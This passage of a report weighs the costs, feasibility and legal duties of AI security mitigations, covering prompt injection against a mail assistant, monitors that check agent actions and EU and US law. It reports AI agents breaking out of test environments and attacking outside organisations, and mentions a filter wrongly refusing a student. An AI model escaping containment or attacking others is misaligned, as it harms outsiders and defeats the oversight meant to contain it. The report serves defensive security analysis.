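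A live service might need 20 tokens a second, which would require a speed-up of about 1,900 times. If encrypted computing became four times faster every year, this would take about five and a half years. Special chips may help. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use* reports that Intel has demonstrated one about 5,000 times faster at this work than Intel's best ordinary processors. But the fastest systems already use GPUs, so the gain over them will be smaller. Encrypted computing is already practical for short tasks that can wait, and its slowness looks temporary.

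The system that Fan and colleagues built would not prevent model theft even if it ran faster. They do not try to protect the weights, which the server holds unencrypted, and they assume that the server carries out the computation honestly. The technique can help a patient keep a medical question private, but it would not help a developer protect its model from spies in its data centre.

### Monitoring inside an AI data centre

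Ordinary network monitoring works well elsewhere but may fail at the speed of AI training. FAI compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train advanced models. These standards largely assume that defenders can inspect traffic as it enters, leaves or crosses a network, but most traffic in a training cluster flows between processors over connections that have no inspection points.

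An operator would need roughly 9,000 inspection devices to monitor the link traffic of 1,000 H100s. This assumes that each H100 fully uses its link speed of 450 gigabytes a second, as listed by You et al., and that one device can handle 50 gigabytes a second. FAI says only that ordinary monitoring "may be infeasible" at such speeds, and a trial on a real cluster would be stronger evidence.

An operator can still monitor the places a thief would have to use. Training runs regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model at that point. FAI recommends strict controls on checkpoint storage and a separate, well-defended network for the systems that manage the cluster. Until a standard for AI data centres exists, FAI advises operators to start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and document where they need substitute controls.

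Mitigations can also obstruct each other. Confidential computing disables detailed GPU monitoring because the monitoring tools could leak protected data. A security team that relies on those tools needs another source of information before enabling confidential computing.

### What 76 experts considered feasible

The 2024 survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* gives a much more optimistic picture. It asked 76 experts about 27 measures, including outside audits, incident reporting, filters on inputs and outputs, and training models to resist attack. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible.

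Few of the experts built AI systems for a living. About 41% worked in academia, 39% for non-profit organisations, and only 8% (six people) in industry. Their fields included democratic processes and discrimination as well as AI safety. The survey mainly asked how effective each measure would be, though experts could also mark a measure as not feasible. An expert who had not thought much about feasibility could easily leave that option unselected.

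The survey also assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them. These assumptions leave out most of what makes a measure hard to deploy. The researchers had also chosen the measures partly for their practicality, so high agreement is unsurprising.

The larger problem is that "feasible" can mean either that a company can carry out a measure or that the measure will work. Any developer with enough computing power can train a model to resist attacks, but the training may not work. A year later, Nasr and colleagues found that none of 12 published mitigations was robust. A demonstration is stronger evidence than a rating because it can fail and others can repeat it on their own systems. The survey is still useful for identifying measures that specialists consider unrealistic, although it found none.

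### Tests before calling a mitigation feasible

A buyer or builder can check a mitigation's feasibility with a few tests, most of which take days rather than months:

1. **Find a working example.** Ask the supplier for a customer of similar size who uses the mitigation every day. A research paper shows that somebody has built it once.
2. **Try it on real tasks.** Take 200 recent requests and count how many the system can no longer complete, paying particular attention to those that depend on instructions in a document. If it completes all 200, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5%.
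3. **Attack it with full knowledge.** Give the testers the design, the policies and several days. For CaMeL, they should try to supply false values as well as hidden commands.
4. **Test it at the busiest hour.** In one test by Wang, Waqas and Smith, a protected GPU reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests. The typical wait for a first token was 21 seconds, compared with three seconds on the unprotected GPU, which still had capacity to spare.
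5. **Check what it needs and what it disables.** A mitigation may require certain hardware, access to a model's internals or staff the company does not have. It may also turn off tools that another mitigation relies on.
6. **Make it fail on purpose.** Load the wrong software and see whether the system still releases the weights, or stop the policy checker and see whether the assistant can still send mail.
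7. **Set a condition for trying again.** If the mitigation fails a test, write down which result would change the decision and who will check for it. For encrypted computing, this might be a speed of 20 tokens a second at a price the company can afford.

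## How to combine the criteria into one ranking

After testing its options, a company may find that one mitigation is cheap, another is effective and a third is easy to build. To choose among them, it needs a rule for combining the criteria. Different rules can put different mitigations first, even when everyone agrees on the figures.

Suppose the company with the mail assistant expects to lose $400,000 a year to prompt injection if it does nothing, and has $150,000 to spend this year. The table shows five options, with new invented figures. Isolation means rebuilding the assistant around two models.

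| Mitigation | Cost | Reduction in expected loss | Loss removed | Removed per dollar | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | $40,000 | 40% | $160,000 | $4.00 | $120,000 |
| Input filter | $20,000 | 15% | $60,000 | $3.00 | $40,000 |
| Isolation | $150,000 | 80% | $320,000 | $2.13 | $170,000 |
| Human approval | $90,000 | 50% | $200,000 | $2.22 | $110,000 |
| Staff training | $10,000 | 5% | $20,000 | $2.00 | $10,000 |

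Permission limits remove the most loss per dollar, while isolation has the largest net benefit. A company that bought only the permission limits would spend little, but it would still face $240,000 of expected loss.

### Three ranking rules

Most ranking methods use one of these rules, or a mixture of them:

- **Compensatory rule.** A good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Ratios and weighted sums both work this way.
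- **Thresholds, then ranking.** The company discards every option that fails a minimum requirement and ranks the rest, usually by cost.
- **Fixed order of criteria.** The company compares options on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties.

Llansó, Noteboom and McNeil (2019), in *Multi-Criteria Selection of Capability-Based Cybersecurity Solutions*, describe a weighted sum for comparing conventional security defences. Its eight criteria include effectiveness, cost, the time needed to install a defence and its impact on the organisation's work. Each defence gets a score between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and the scale is reversed where less is better. A security engineer gives each criterion a weight, and a program multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The researchers tested the program on synthetic data, mainly for speed, so they did not show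 that it leads to better decisions.

The next table applies a simpler weighted sum to the mail assistant. The score for low cost is 1 − (cost / $150,000), and the scores for knowledge and feasibility are invented.

| Mitigation | Effectiveness | Low cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total, equal weights | Total, effectiveness × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.93 | 4.53 |
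| Input filter | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.72 | 3.32 |
| Isolation | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 4.90 |
| Human approval | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.70 | 4.70 |
| Staff training | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.88 | 3.08 |

With equal weights, training comes second even though it removes the least loss, and isolation comes last. Human approval comes first if effectiveness counts four times as much as each of the other criteria, and isolation comes first if effectiveness counts five times as much. The company should therefore agree on the weights before calculating the totals, and then check how much the weights can change before a different mitigation comes first.

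A weighted sum can rank an impossible mitigation first. Suppose the company cannot rebuild the assistant at all, so isolation scores 0 for feasibility. If effectiveness has a weight of 7, isolation still comes first, with 6.0 points to human approval's 5.7. Feasibility therefore works better as a threshold than as a source of points. A ratio avoids the problem because an infeasible mitigation removes no loss.

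Thresholds have a different weakness in that they can exclude an option that misses by a tiny margin. CISA's entry criteria, which kept zero trust off its baseline, are thresholds.

If a company applies the criteria in a fixed order, with effectiveness first, a mitigation that removes 80% of the loss for $150,000 outranks one that removes 79% for $10,000. The company can reduce this problem by grouping scores into bands and treating everything in a band as equal, much as Australia's list does with its five grades of effectiveness, but each boundary between bands then works like a threshold.

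### How the July 2026 agenda ranked its projects

Gekker and colleagues used a ratio in the agenda for AI security that RAND and Irregular published in July 2026. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each would take, which covered organisational complexity and coordination as well as money. Researchers then searched for existing efforts with the same aim and calculated

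cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The extra 1 stands for the new project. Because the researchers did not know how much each existing effort contributed, they divided the credit equally. A project that would be the tenth of its kind therefore gets a tenth of the credit.

The last column below shows the number that the formula divides importance by. Because these numbers come from rounded published scores, the larger ones are approximate.

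| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Importance divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub for AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

Confidential computing scores almost five times as high as the resource hub on importance, but the hub scores roughly 100 times as high on cost-effectiveness. Across these five projects, importance varies about fivefold, while the divisor varies several hundredfold, so the cost-effectiveness ranking mostly reflects effort and the number of existing projects.

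The importance scores depend heavily on how the researchers converted the ratings. To match the descriptions in their scoring guide, they changed 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging. If ten experts all rate a project 4, it averages 10, but if three of them rate it 5 instead, it averages 37. A project with eight 3s and two 5s averages 20.8, so it outranks one that all ten experts rated 4.

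One expert's rating can change a project's rank considerably on this scale. The published average for confidential computing is consistent with four experts rating it 5 and seven rating it 4. If one of those four had chosen 4, the average would have been 34.5, and the project would have dropped from fourth place in importance to tenth. The scale is reasonable if the experts meant that a 5 was ten times as important as a 4. A company that uses the scale should ask its own raters whether they mean that.

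The formula also suits a funder better than a company choosing mitigations. A funder has good reason to avoid a crowded field, because its money may add little there. A company adopting a mitigation benefits from earlier work, which may bring finished products, experienced staff and published tests. Llansó and colleagues accordingly give a defence a better score if the organisation has already installed part of it. The low cost-effectiveness of confidential computing is no reason for a company to avoid buying it, because the experts were rating the work of developing production-ready systems for the whole field, not the price of renting a protected machine.

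Some of the researchers could profit from the agenda. Two of the agenda's authors co-founded Irregular and hold shares in it, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Irregular sells red teaming, security assessments and audits, and the agenda recommends developing specifications or protocols for all of these. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them whether the method could favour those interests. The participating experts scored importance and effort, which limits the authors' influence on the ranking, but the authors' teams drew up the initial list of projects.

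Gekker and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. The expert groups were small, and the researchers recruited them largely through professional networks. The count of existing efforts may miss confidential work by companies and governments. The steep scale may also exaggerate extreme ratings.

The agenda publishes separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness instead of relying on the ratio alone. Only two projects originally qualified for both. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* explains that the most cost-effective projects are foundational, while many of the most important are among the hardest to carry out. With two lists, the reader still has to choose between the criteria, but a single list would have placed either the resource hub or confidential computing near the bottom.

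### Choosing a combination for the mail assistant

If mitigations fail independently, the share of the loss that remains after combining them is the product of the shares that remain after each one alone. Permission limits leave 60% of the loss, the filter 85% and human approval 50%, so together they leave 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.50 = 25.5% and remove 74.5%.

| Combination | Cost | Loss removed | Loss left | Net benefit |
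|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and filter | $60,000 | 49.0% | $204,000 | $136,000 |
| Limits and approval | $130,000 | 70.0% | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Limits, filter and approval | $150,000 | 74.5% | $102,000 | $148,000 |
| Isolation | $150,000 | 80.0% | $80,000 | $170,000 |
| Limits, filter, approval and training | $160,000 | 75.8% | $96,900 | $143,100 |

Suppose the company ranks by ratio and recalculates after every purchase. It buys permission limits first. The filter would then remove 15% of the remaining $240,000 in expected loss, or $1.80 per dollar spent ($36,000 in total). Human approval would remove $1.33 per dollar and isolation $1.28. The company buys the filter next and then human approval, which uses up the budget. These three mitigations remove $298,000 of expected loss, but isolation alone would have removed $320,000 for the same money.

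Comparing net benefits favors isolation instead. Adding another mitigation to it would cost more than it saves, even with a larger budget. Permission limits, for instance, would cost $40,000 and remove 40% of the remaining $80,000, or $32,000.

Now suppose the company requires any plan to remove at least 75% of the expected loss. Isolation passes, but the combination of limits, filter and approval fails by only $2,000 of expected loss a year. It would pass if the filter removed 17% of the loss instead of 15%, and nobody can estimate a filter's effect that precisely. The company should treat a result this close to the threshold as a reason to check its estimates, not as proof that one plan is safe enough and the other isn't.

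The answer changes again if isolation is infeasible, for example because the company rents the assistant. Permission limits and human approval together then have the largest net benefit, at $150,000. The filter had the second-best ratio in the first table, but after these two purchases it would cost $20,000 and remove only $18,000 of loss. No plan within the budget meets the 75% requirement.

*An Approach to Select Cost-Effective Risk Countermeasures Exemplified in CORAS* (Tran, Solhaug and Stølen, 2013) describes a method for this situation. The method keeps only the combinations of countermeasures that make every risk acceptable, then picks the one with the lowest overall cost, counting both the price of the countermeasures and the remaining losses. If no combination qualifies, the organisation must either find new countermeasures or change what it considers acceptable. The company with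 the mail assistant could spend another $10,000 on training, which would bring the reduction to 75.8%. Meeting the requirement this way would give a net benefit $6,900 lower than limits and approval alone. The company could also stop the assistant from writing to outsiders, or openly accept a little more risk.

Isolation could also drop from first place even if it is feasible. Its estimated cost is $150,000 and its net benefit is $20,000 higher than that of limits and approval, so it would no longer be the best choice if it cost more than $170,000. Lost usefulness could easily add that much to the cost. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL, the best-known system of this type, on an agent that completed 80% of harmless tasks without protection and 30% with CaMeL. A company should try isolation on its own tasks before relying on the $150,000 estimate.

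### When mitigations overlap

The figure of 74.5% is probably too high. Multiplying the chances that each layer misses an attack is correct only if the layers fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If two mitigations miss the same attacks, together they reduce loss by less than this calculation predicts.

At worst, human approval would stop everything that the permission limits and the filter stop. The three would then remove only 50% of the loss, and the company would have spent $60,000 on mitigations that added nothing. A less extreme case is more likely. Attacks that look like ordinary business may get past the filter and also fool the employee who approves the result. If approval removes only 30% of the loss that the other two leave, the three together remove 64.3%, and approval saves $61,200 but costs $90,000. To cover its cost, approval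 would have to remove at least 44% of the loss that the other two leave.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap for systems that check an AI agent's actions before they happen. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules, and the others were AI models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
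|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding the second judge helped much less than one would expect from its own score, because it tended to miss the same actions as the first. The fixed rules missed more actions than either judge, but they were better at catching what a judge had missed. In another test, an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A company should therefore evaluate an additional mitigation on the attacks that its existing mitigations miss.

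Yang's test detected no link between the rules and the judges, but that does not establish that they are independent. No attacker in the study adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. A check can also fail independently and still perform poorly. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud systems.

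How a company counts referrals to a human can also change the ranking. Some of the checks could send an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether such an action counted as stopped. If the mail assistant's filter refers suspicious messages to an employee, the company should credit the filter only with the attacks the employee then rejects.

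Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage in mixing types of mitigation against prompt injection. They tested 13 defences in 65 arrangements. Pairs of defences that both changed or filtered text let through 7.1% of attacks on average, compared with 1.7% for pairs that combined a text defence with a limit or check on the agent's actions.

Adding more defences could do great harm to usefulness:

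| Defences | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tailored attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | – |
| Text markers and tool restriction | 0.4% | 77.5% | 8.0% |
| Text markers, two text cleaners and an action check | 0.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The four-part combination looks slightly safer against standard attacks only because the agent completes hardly any tasks. Attacks tailored to each combination succeeded as often against it as against the pair. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of its 38 failures on harmless tasks to interactions between defences. In one arrangement, for example, a defence added a marker to a file's number, and the agent then could not find the file. Passing more information from one defence to the next raised the four-part combination's completion rate from 5% to 35%, still less than half the pair's rate.

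The costs of mitigations do not simply add up either. If the company's filter rewrites a message, the employee may have to read the original before approving a reply, which slows approval. The company should therefore measure usefulness with the whole combination switched on.

Tran and colleagues show how to include overlap in the calculation. In their example, a system that monitors patients at home is expected to have 30 network failures in ten years. A second connection would prevent 70% of them, and so would paying the network provider for guaranteed quality. But the guarantee reduces the effect of the second connection by 30%, from 70% to 49%.

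This changes the decision for a patient service that already has the second connection and a spare handheld device. The guarantee costs $15,000 and saves $14,400, so it isn't worth buying. If the two measures were independent, it would save about $20,200. The company with the mail assistant could estimate overlap in the same way, by running a set of attacks against each pair of mitigations and counting how many get past both.

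### Mitigations that others cannot replace

Under a compensatory rule, enough minor mitigations can make up for a missing major one. Some methods forbid this. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, divide the mitigations against each type of attack into core and optional ones. A core mitigation blocks something the attack needs, while an optional one adds further protection. Their method has four steps:

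1. An assessor looks for evidence of each security control in a project's files and scores it from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong).
2. A mitigation that needs several controls gets the score of the weakest. Where any one of several controls would do, the strongest counts.
3. A program rates how feasible each attack is, also from 0 to 3. It begins with the worst rating, which applies if any core mitigation is missing, however strong the others are.
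4. If that rating does not apply, the program checks the next one down, and so on in a fixed order.

Huang and colleagues assessed five open-source AI projects against 54 types of attack, then recalculated the results as if each project had strengthened up to eight of its controls to the maximum. The total risk scores fell by between 7% and 18%. A manager who saw only these totals would have missed that the worst score did not change in any project, because there was still no adequate core mitigation for at least one type of attack.

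The worst scores may be partly due to limited evidence, because the assessors used only public files and counted a control as missing if they found no sign of it. They could not credit measures that a company runs privately. The method also does not estimate how often attacks happen or how much they cost, so it can show that a defence has a gap but not how much the company should pay to close it.

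Rules based on the weakest element are also sensitive to individual scores. When a second assessor rescored two of the projects, the two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one point in all but one. But in seven cases, one assessor scored a control 0 and the other did not, and under this method, that difference is decisive for a core mitigation. A company using this rule should have two people check every zero.

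Deep and colleagues provide some evidence on whether other mitigations can replace a core one. The output check is a natural candidate for a core mitigation because it allowed no leaks in their tests. Without it, a combination of defences that relied on the model still allowed some leaks, but the worst scored only 0.10 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. When each of those defences was used alone, the worst leak scored at least 0.9. A company might accept the combination if it can tolerate small leaks, but it should insist on the output check if any leak would be a disaster.

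For the mail assistant, the company might require at least one mitigation outside the model that limits what the assistant can do. Permission limits or isolation would meet this requirement. The filter, human approval and training together would not, although they remove an estimated 59.6% of the loss for $120,000. Permission limits combined with the filter would meet it, although they remove only 49% of the loss.

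The rule makes more sense the less the company trusts its estimates. If human approval really removes half the loss, the company misses an opportunity by rejecting the first combination. But that figure depends on how carefully employees read what they approve, while the effect of permission limits does not. By following the rule, the company gives up some expected benefit to protect itself in case its estimate for approval is badly wrong.

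Some mitigations also depend on others to work. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (Léveillé and Jaskolka, 2026) describes software that lets an analyst mark controls as mandatory and specify which ones require others. The software generates only the combinations that meet these conditions and fit the budget, then looks for one that works well against the expected attacker. The company with the mail assistant could specify that human approval requires the removal of hidden characters.

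Léveillé and Jaskolka's method doesn't require attack probabilities, but the analyst still has to rate, from 0 to 1, how well each control meets each security objective for each asset. The researchers demonstrated the method on a fictional Canadian military system, so nobody yet knows whether the controls it selects would work against real attackers.

### Longer lists, and asking an AI model to rank them

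Five mitigations can form 31 combinations, which a spreadsheet can compare easily, but 15 can form 32,767 and 37 can form about 137 billion. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) describes a method for larger problems. It represents the possible attacks as a network of steps and multiplies the attacker's chances of success at each step along a route. It then looks for the set of mitigations that most reduces the chance of success on the attacker's best remaining route. Checking every set becomes impractical for large networks, but a specialised program can usually solve one with 20,000 points in under four minutes.

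The estimates are therefore a bigger obstacle than the calculation. Malacaria and Zhang stress that nobody can observe the true effectiveness of the controls, so their "optimal" solution is optimal only if the assumed figures are right. A company can vary each figure within a plausible range and see which mitigations stay in the best plan. In the mail-assistant example without isolation, the best plan includes permission limits whether human approval removes 30% or 50% of the remaining loss, but it leaves out approval at 30%. The company can buy the limits now and test approval on a small group of employees before paying for it.

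An AI model can also suggest a ranking, but the result can be unreliable. In tests by Malacaria and Zhang, models often chose sets of controls close to the best solution when the network was small and described explicitly. Their judgements became less reliable as the networks grew, and small changes in wording could alter the rankings substantially. Labelling a poor plan "optimal" could make models rank it above much better ones.

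A supplier's description of its own product could have the same effect. A company that uses a model for this should replace product names with neutral labels, remove any praise and ask again with the options in a different order. For a list as short as the mail assistant's, the company can do the arithmetic in the spreadsheet and use the model to suggest mitigations and attacks it may have overlooked.

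## Who bears the cost, and what the law requires

The rankings for the mail assistant include only the company's own costs and losses. But an assistant hijacked by prompt injection can also leak a customer's medical details or send a supplier a fraudulent request, and these people had no say in how much the company spent on security. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The last point of dispute is whether a company should count such losses when it chooses mitigations, and who should make it do so.

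### When a worthwhile mitigation does not pay

Suppose a mitigation costs a firm $100,000, saves it $60,000 in expected losses and saves other people $200,000. The firm declines to buy it because it would be $40,000 worse off, although society as a whole would gain $160,000. Better estimates of risk would not change the decision, because the firm has already calculated its own costs and savings correctly.

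A government or court can make the mitigation worth buying for the firm. If the firm had to compensate other people for more than 20% of their losses, buying the mitigation would save it money. A fine would work if the firm expected to pay more than $40,000 on average, so a regulator that catches one offender in ten would have to charge over $400,000. A grant of just over $40,000 would also be enough. The law could instead require the mitigation, but then somebody would have to check that the firm has it.

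Externalities affect how much a firm spends as well as what it buys. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, a firm facing a $1 million loss did best by spending $123,600. If a breach would also cost other people $2 million, the best amount for everyone together is about $287,300. Spending that much would lower the chance of a successful attack from 22.4% to 12.9%.

Recent incidents show how losses can fall on outsiders. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments over the summer. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. The two developers would have had to pay for stronger containment, but much of the benefit would have gone to the four victims.

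A mitigation can also burden people other than the developer. A filter that wrongly refuses a chemistry student's question wastes the student's time, so a full calculation has to include such losses.

It also matters who can prevent the harm most cheaply. If 1,000 companies rent the same assistant and each spends $10,000 on its own filter, they spend $10 million in total. The supplier might build one filter for all of them for $500,000. A rule requiring the supplier to do so would then save $9.5 million. However, only the customers can decide which of their files the assistant may open.

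### Cost and feasibility in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the mail assistant because mail contains personal data. Article 32 (reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 32 GDPR Security of processing*) requires a company to provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account "the state of the art" and "the costs of implementation". The duty covers the company that decides how to use the data and any supplier that processes it on that company's behalf.

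"State of the art" roughly combines knowledge and feasibility, since a company can only be expected to use measures that specialists recognise and that are available. Cost counts too, but under a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 32*, companies should weigh it "in relation to the risks". Those risks are to the people whose data the company holds, so it can't reject a mitigation merely because it would not recover the price. Article 32 doesn't specify how much a company should spend to reduce a given risk, so two careful companies could reach different answers.

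The NIS2 directive (European Union, 2022) sets a similar test for "essential and important entities", which are mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. They must consider the state of the art, relevant standards and "the cost of implementation". Proportionality depends on an organisation's size and exposure to risk, and on how likely and severe incidents are. The severity of incidents includes "their societal and economic impact", so losses to outsiders also count.

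Under NIS2, organisations weigh cost against risk, but their security measures must cover at least ten areas, including incident handling, backups, supplier security and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. A hospital can choose a cheaper backup system, but it can't skip backups, even if the money would reduce risk more elsewhere. Senior managers must approve the measures and take training in cybersecurity risk, and they can be held liable if their organisation breaks the rules.

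The EU's AI Act has a stricter test for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design, and to control those they cannot eliminate. The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable". An earlier draft would have required developers to reduce risks as far as possible. Developers must also consider how much technical knowledge they can expect from the organisations that use the system. Article 15 also requires appropriate cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and similar attacks where appropriate.

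The risk-reduction test in Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not mention cost, unlike the security requirements in the GDPR and NIS2. A developer could still argue that a ruinously expensive measure isn't feasible in practice, or that the remaining risk is acceptable without it. No court has ruled on either argument, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, the duty is less specific. *Article 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, this protection should last for the model's entire lifecycle where appropriate. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they specify the attackers their security should stop.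 This part of the law is therefore closest to the view that the expected attacker should determine the security requirement.

The rules take effect at different times:

| Provision | Applies to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that process personal data | 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Essential and important entities | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
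| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates come from *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due in August 2026, and those for systems built into products in August 2027. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first of the original deadlines.

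That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also contains the clearest recent example of a legal test for AI safeguards. It bans certain AI systems that can generate sexual images of people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. A popular filter that fails against simple rewording would probably not pass. Courts could apply the same reasoning to prompt injection, although the ban concerns misuse by users rather than attacks by outsiders.

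### What the Commission has done since August

The European Commission can now request information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, however, it describes technical discussions with providers as its first choice and reserves formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

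Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If this developer could save €30 million by leaving out a security measure, the fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying the maximum was above 10%.

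The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's breaches. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, but on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

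The outcome may depend on an exemption for research, because the agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers such tests, developers will have weaker legal reasons to contain their most capable models before release, when outsiders may already be at risk.

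The European Commission, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), announced a channel through which companies that build on someone else's model can report its provider. The company with the mail assistant could use this channel if it had built the assistant on a rented model and suspected the provider of breaking the Act.

### The American negligence test

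In the United States, people who suffer losses can sometimes sue for negligence. The best-known formula for negligence comes from a shipping case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge in New York Harbor broke loose after a tug's crew failed to secure it properly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and so could not call for help.

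Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

*B* < *PL*.

Hand decided that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

A precaution rarely removes the whole risk, so it makes sense to compare its cost with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a $30,000 monitoring service would cut the chance of a $1 million loss to customers from 5% to 4%. *PL* is $50,000, but the service would prevent only $10,000 of expected loss, so a company could reasonably decline it. This is the same as comparing a mitigation's cost with *pH* − *p*′*H*′, except that other people bear the losses.

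The firm that declined a $100,000 mitigation would fail this test, because the mitigation would have saved other people $200,000. But the threat of a lawsuit would change the firm's decision only if it expected to pay more than 20% of those people's losses. It may expect to pay less, because victims may not find out which company was responsible. Those who do must prove that the mitigation would have prevented the harm, and many American courts restrict claims for purely financial losses.

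Courts also lack the numbers for a precise calculation. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand himself wrote that only the burden could ever be quantified, and often not even that. A judge or jury usually has to form an overall view of whether a precaution was reasonable. A company can help its case by keeping a dated record of the mitigations it considered, its estimates and its reasons for rejecting some of them.

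### Why common practice is not a complete defence

A company may be liable even if it used the same mitigations as everybody else. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand ruled on two tugs that were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time. Hand still held the owners of these tugs liable, writing that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

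Common practice is still useful evidence of what is reasonable, but under the decision it doesn't settle the question. Limiting what the mail assistant's account can open resembles the radio because it is cheap, available and effective. It works however an attacker words an instruction. A court could expect a company to do this even if its competitors did not. It would be harder to argue that every company should have rebuilt its assistant around two models, because the rebuild costs far more and may stop the assistant from doing useful work.

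A federal appeals court decided both cases under maritime law. They have been very influential, but state courts, which decide many negligence claims, can use other tests. No reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied either decision to the security of an AI system.

### How RAND would change developers' incentives

Lawsuits usually begin after the harm, but regulators can act earlier. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares security rules from other high-risk industries, covering nuclear plants, chemical sites, electricity, health records and payment cards. Its starting point is that these rules all began because regulators or industry bodies thought market forces alone would not produce enough security. The study also drew on 17 interviews, though few were with current employees of AI developers.

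Two US cases suggest that rules achieve little if nobody checks compliance. Health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When the regulators began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. In 2019, audits of Defense Department contractors similarly found missing multi-factor authentication and poor management of vulnerabilities.

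Checking compliance requires money and skilled staff. The health regulator's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. Private inspection can fail too. Some scanning tools for the payment-card industry missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

Mitch and colleagues describe four options for AI developers and judge them as follows:

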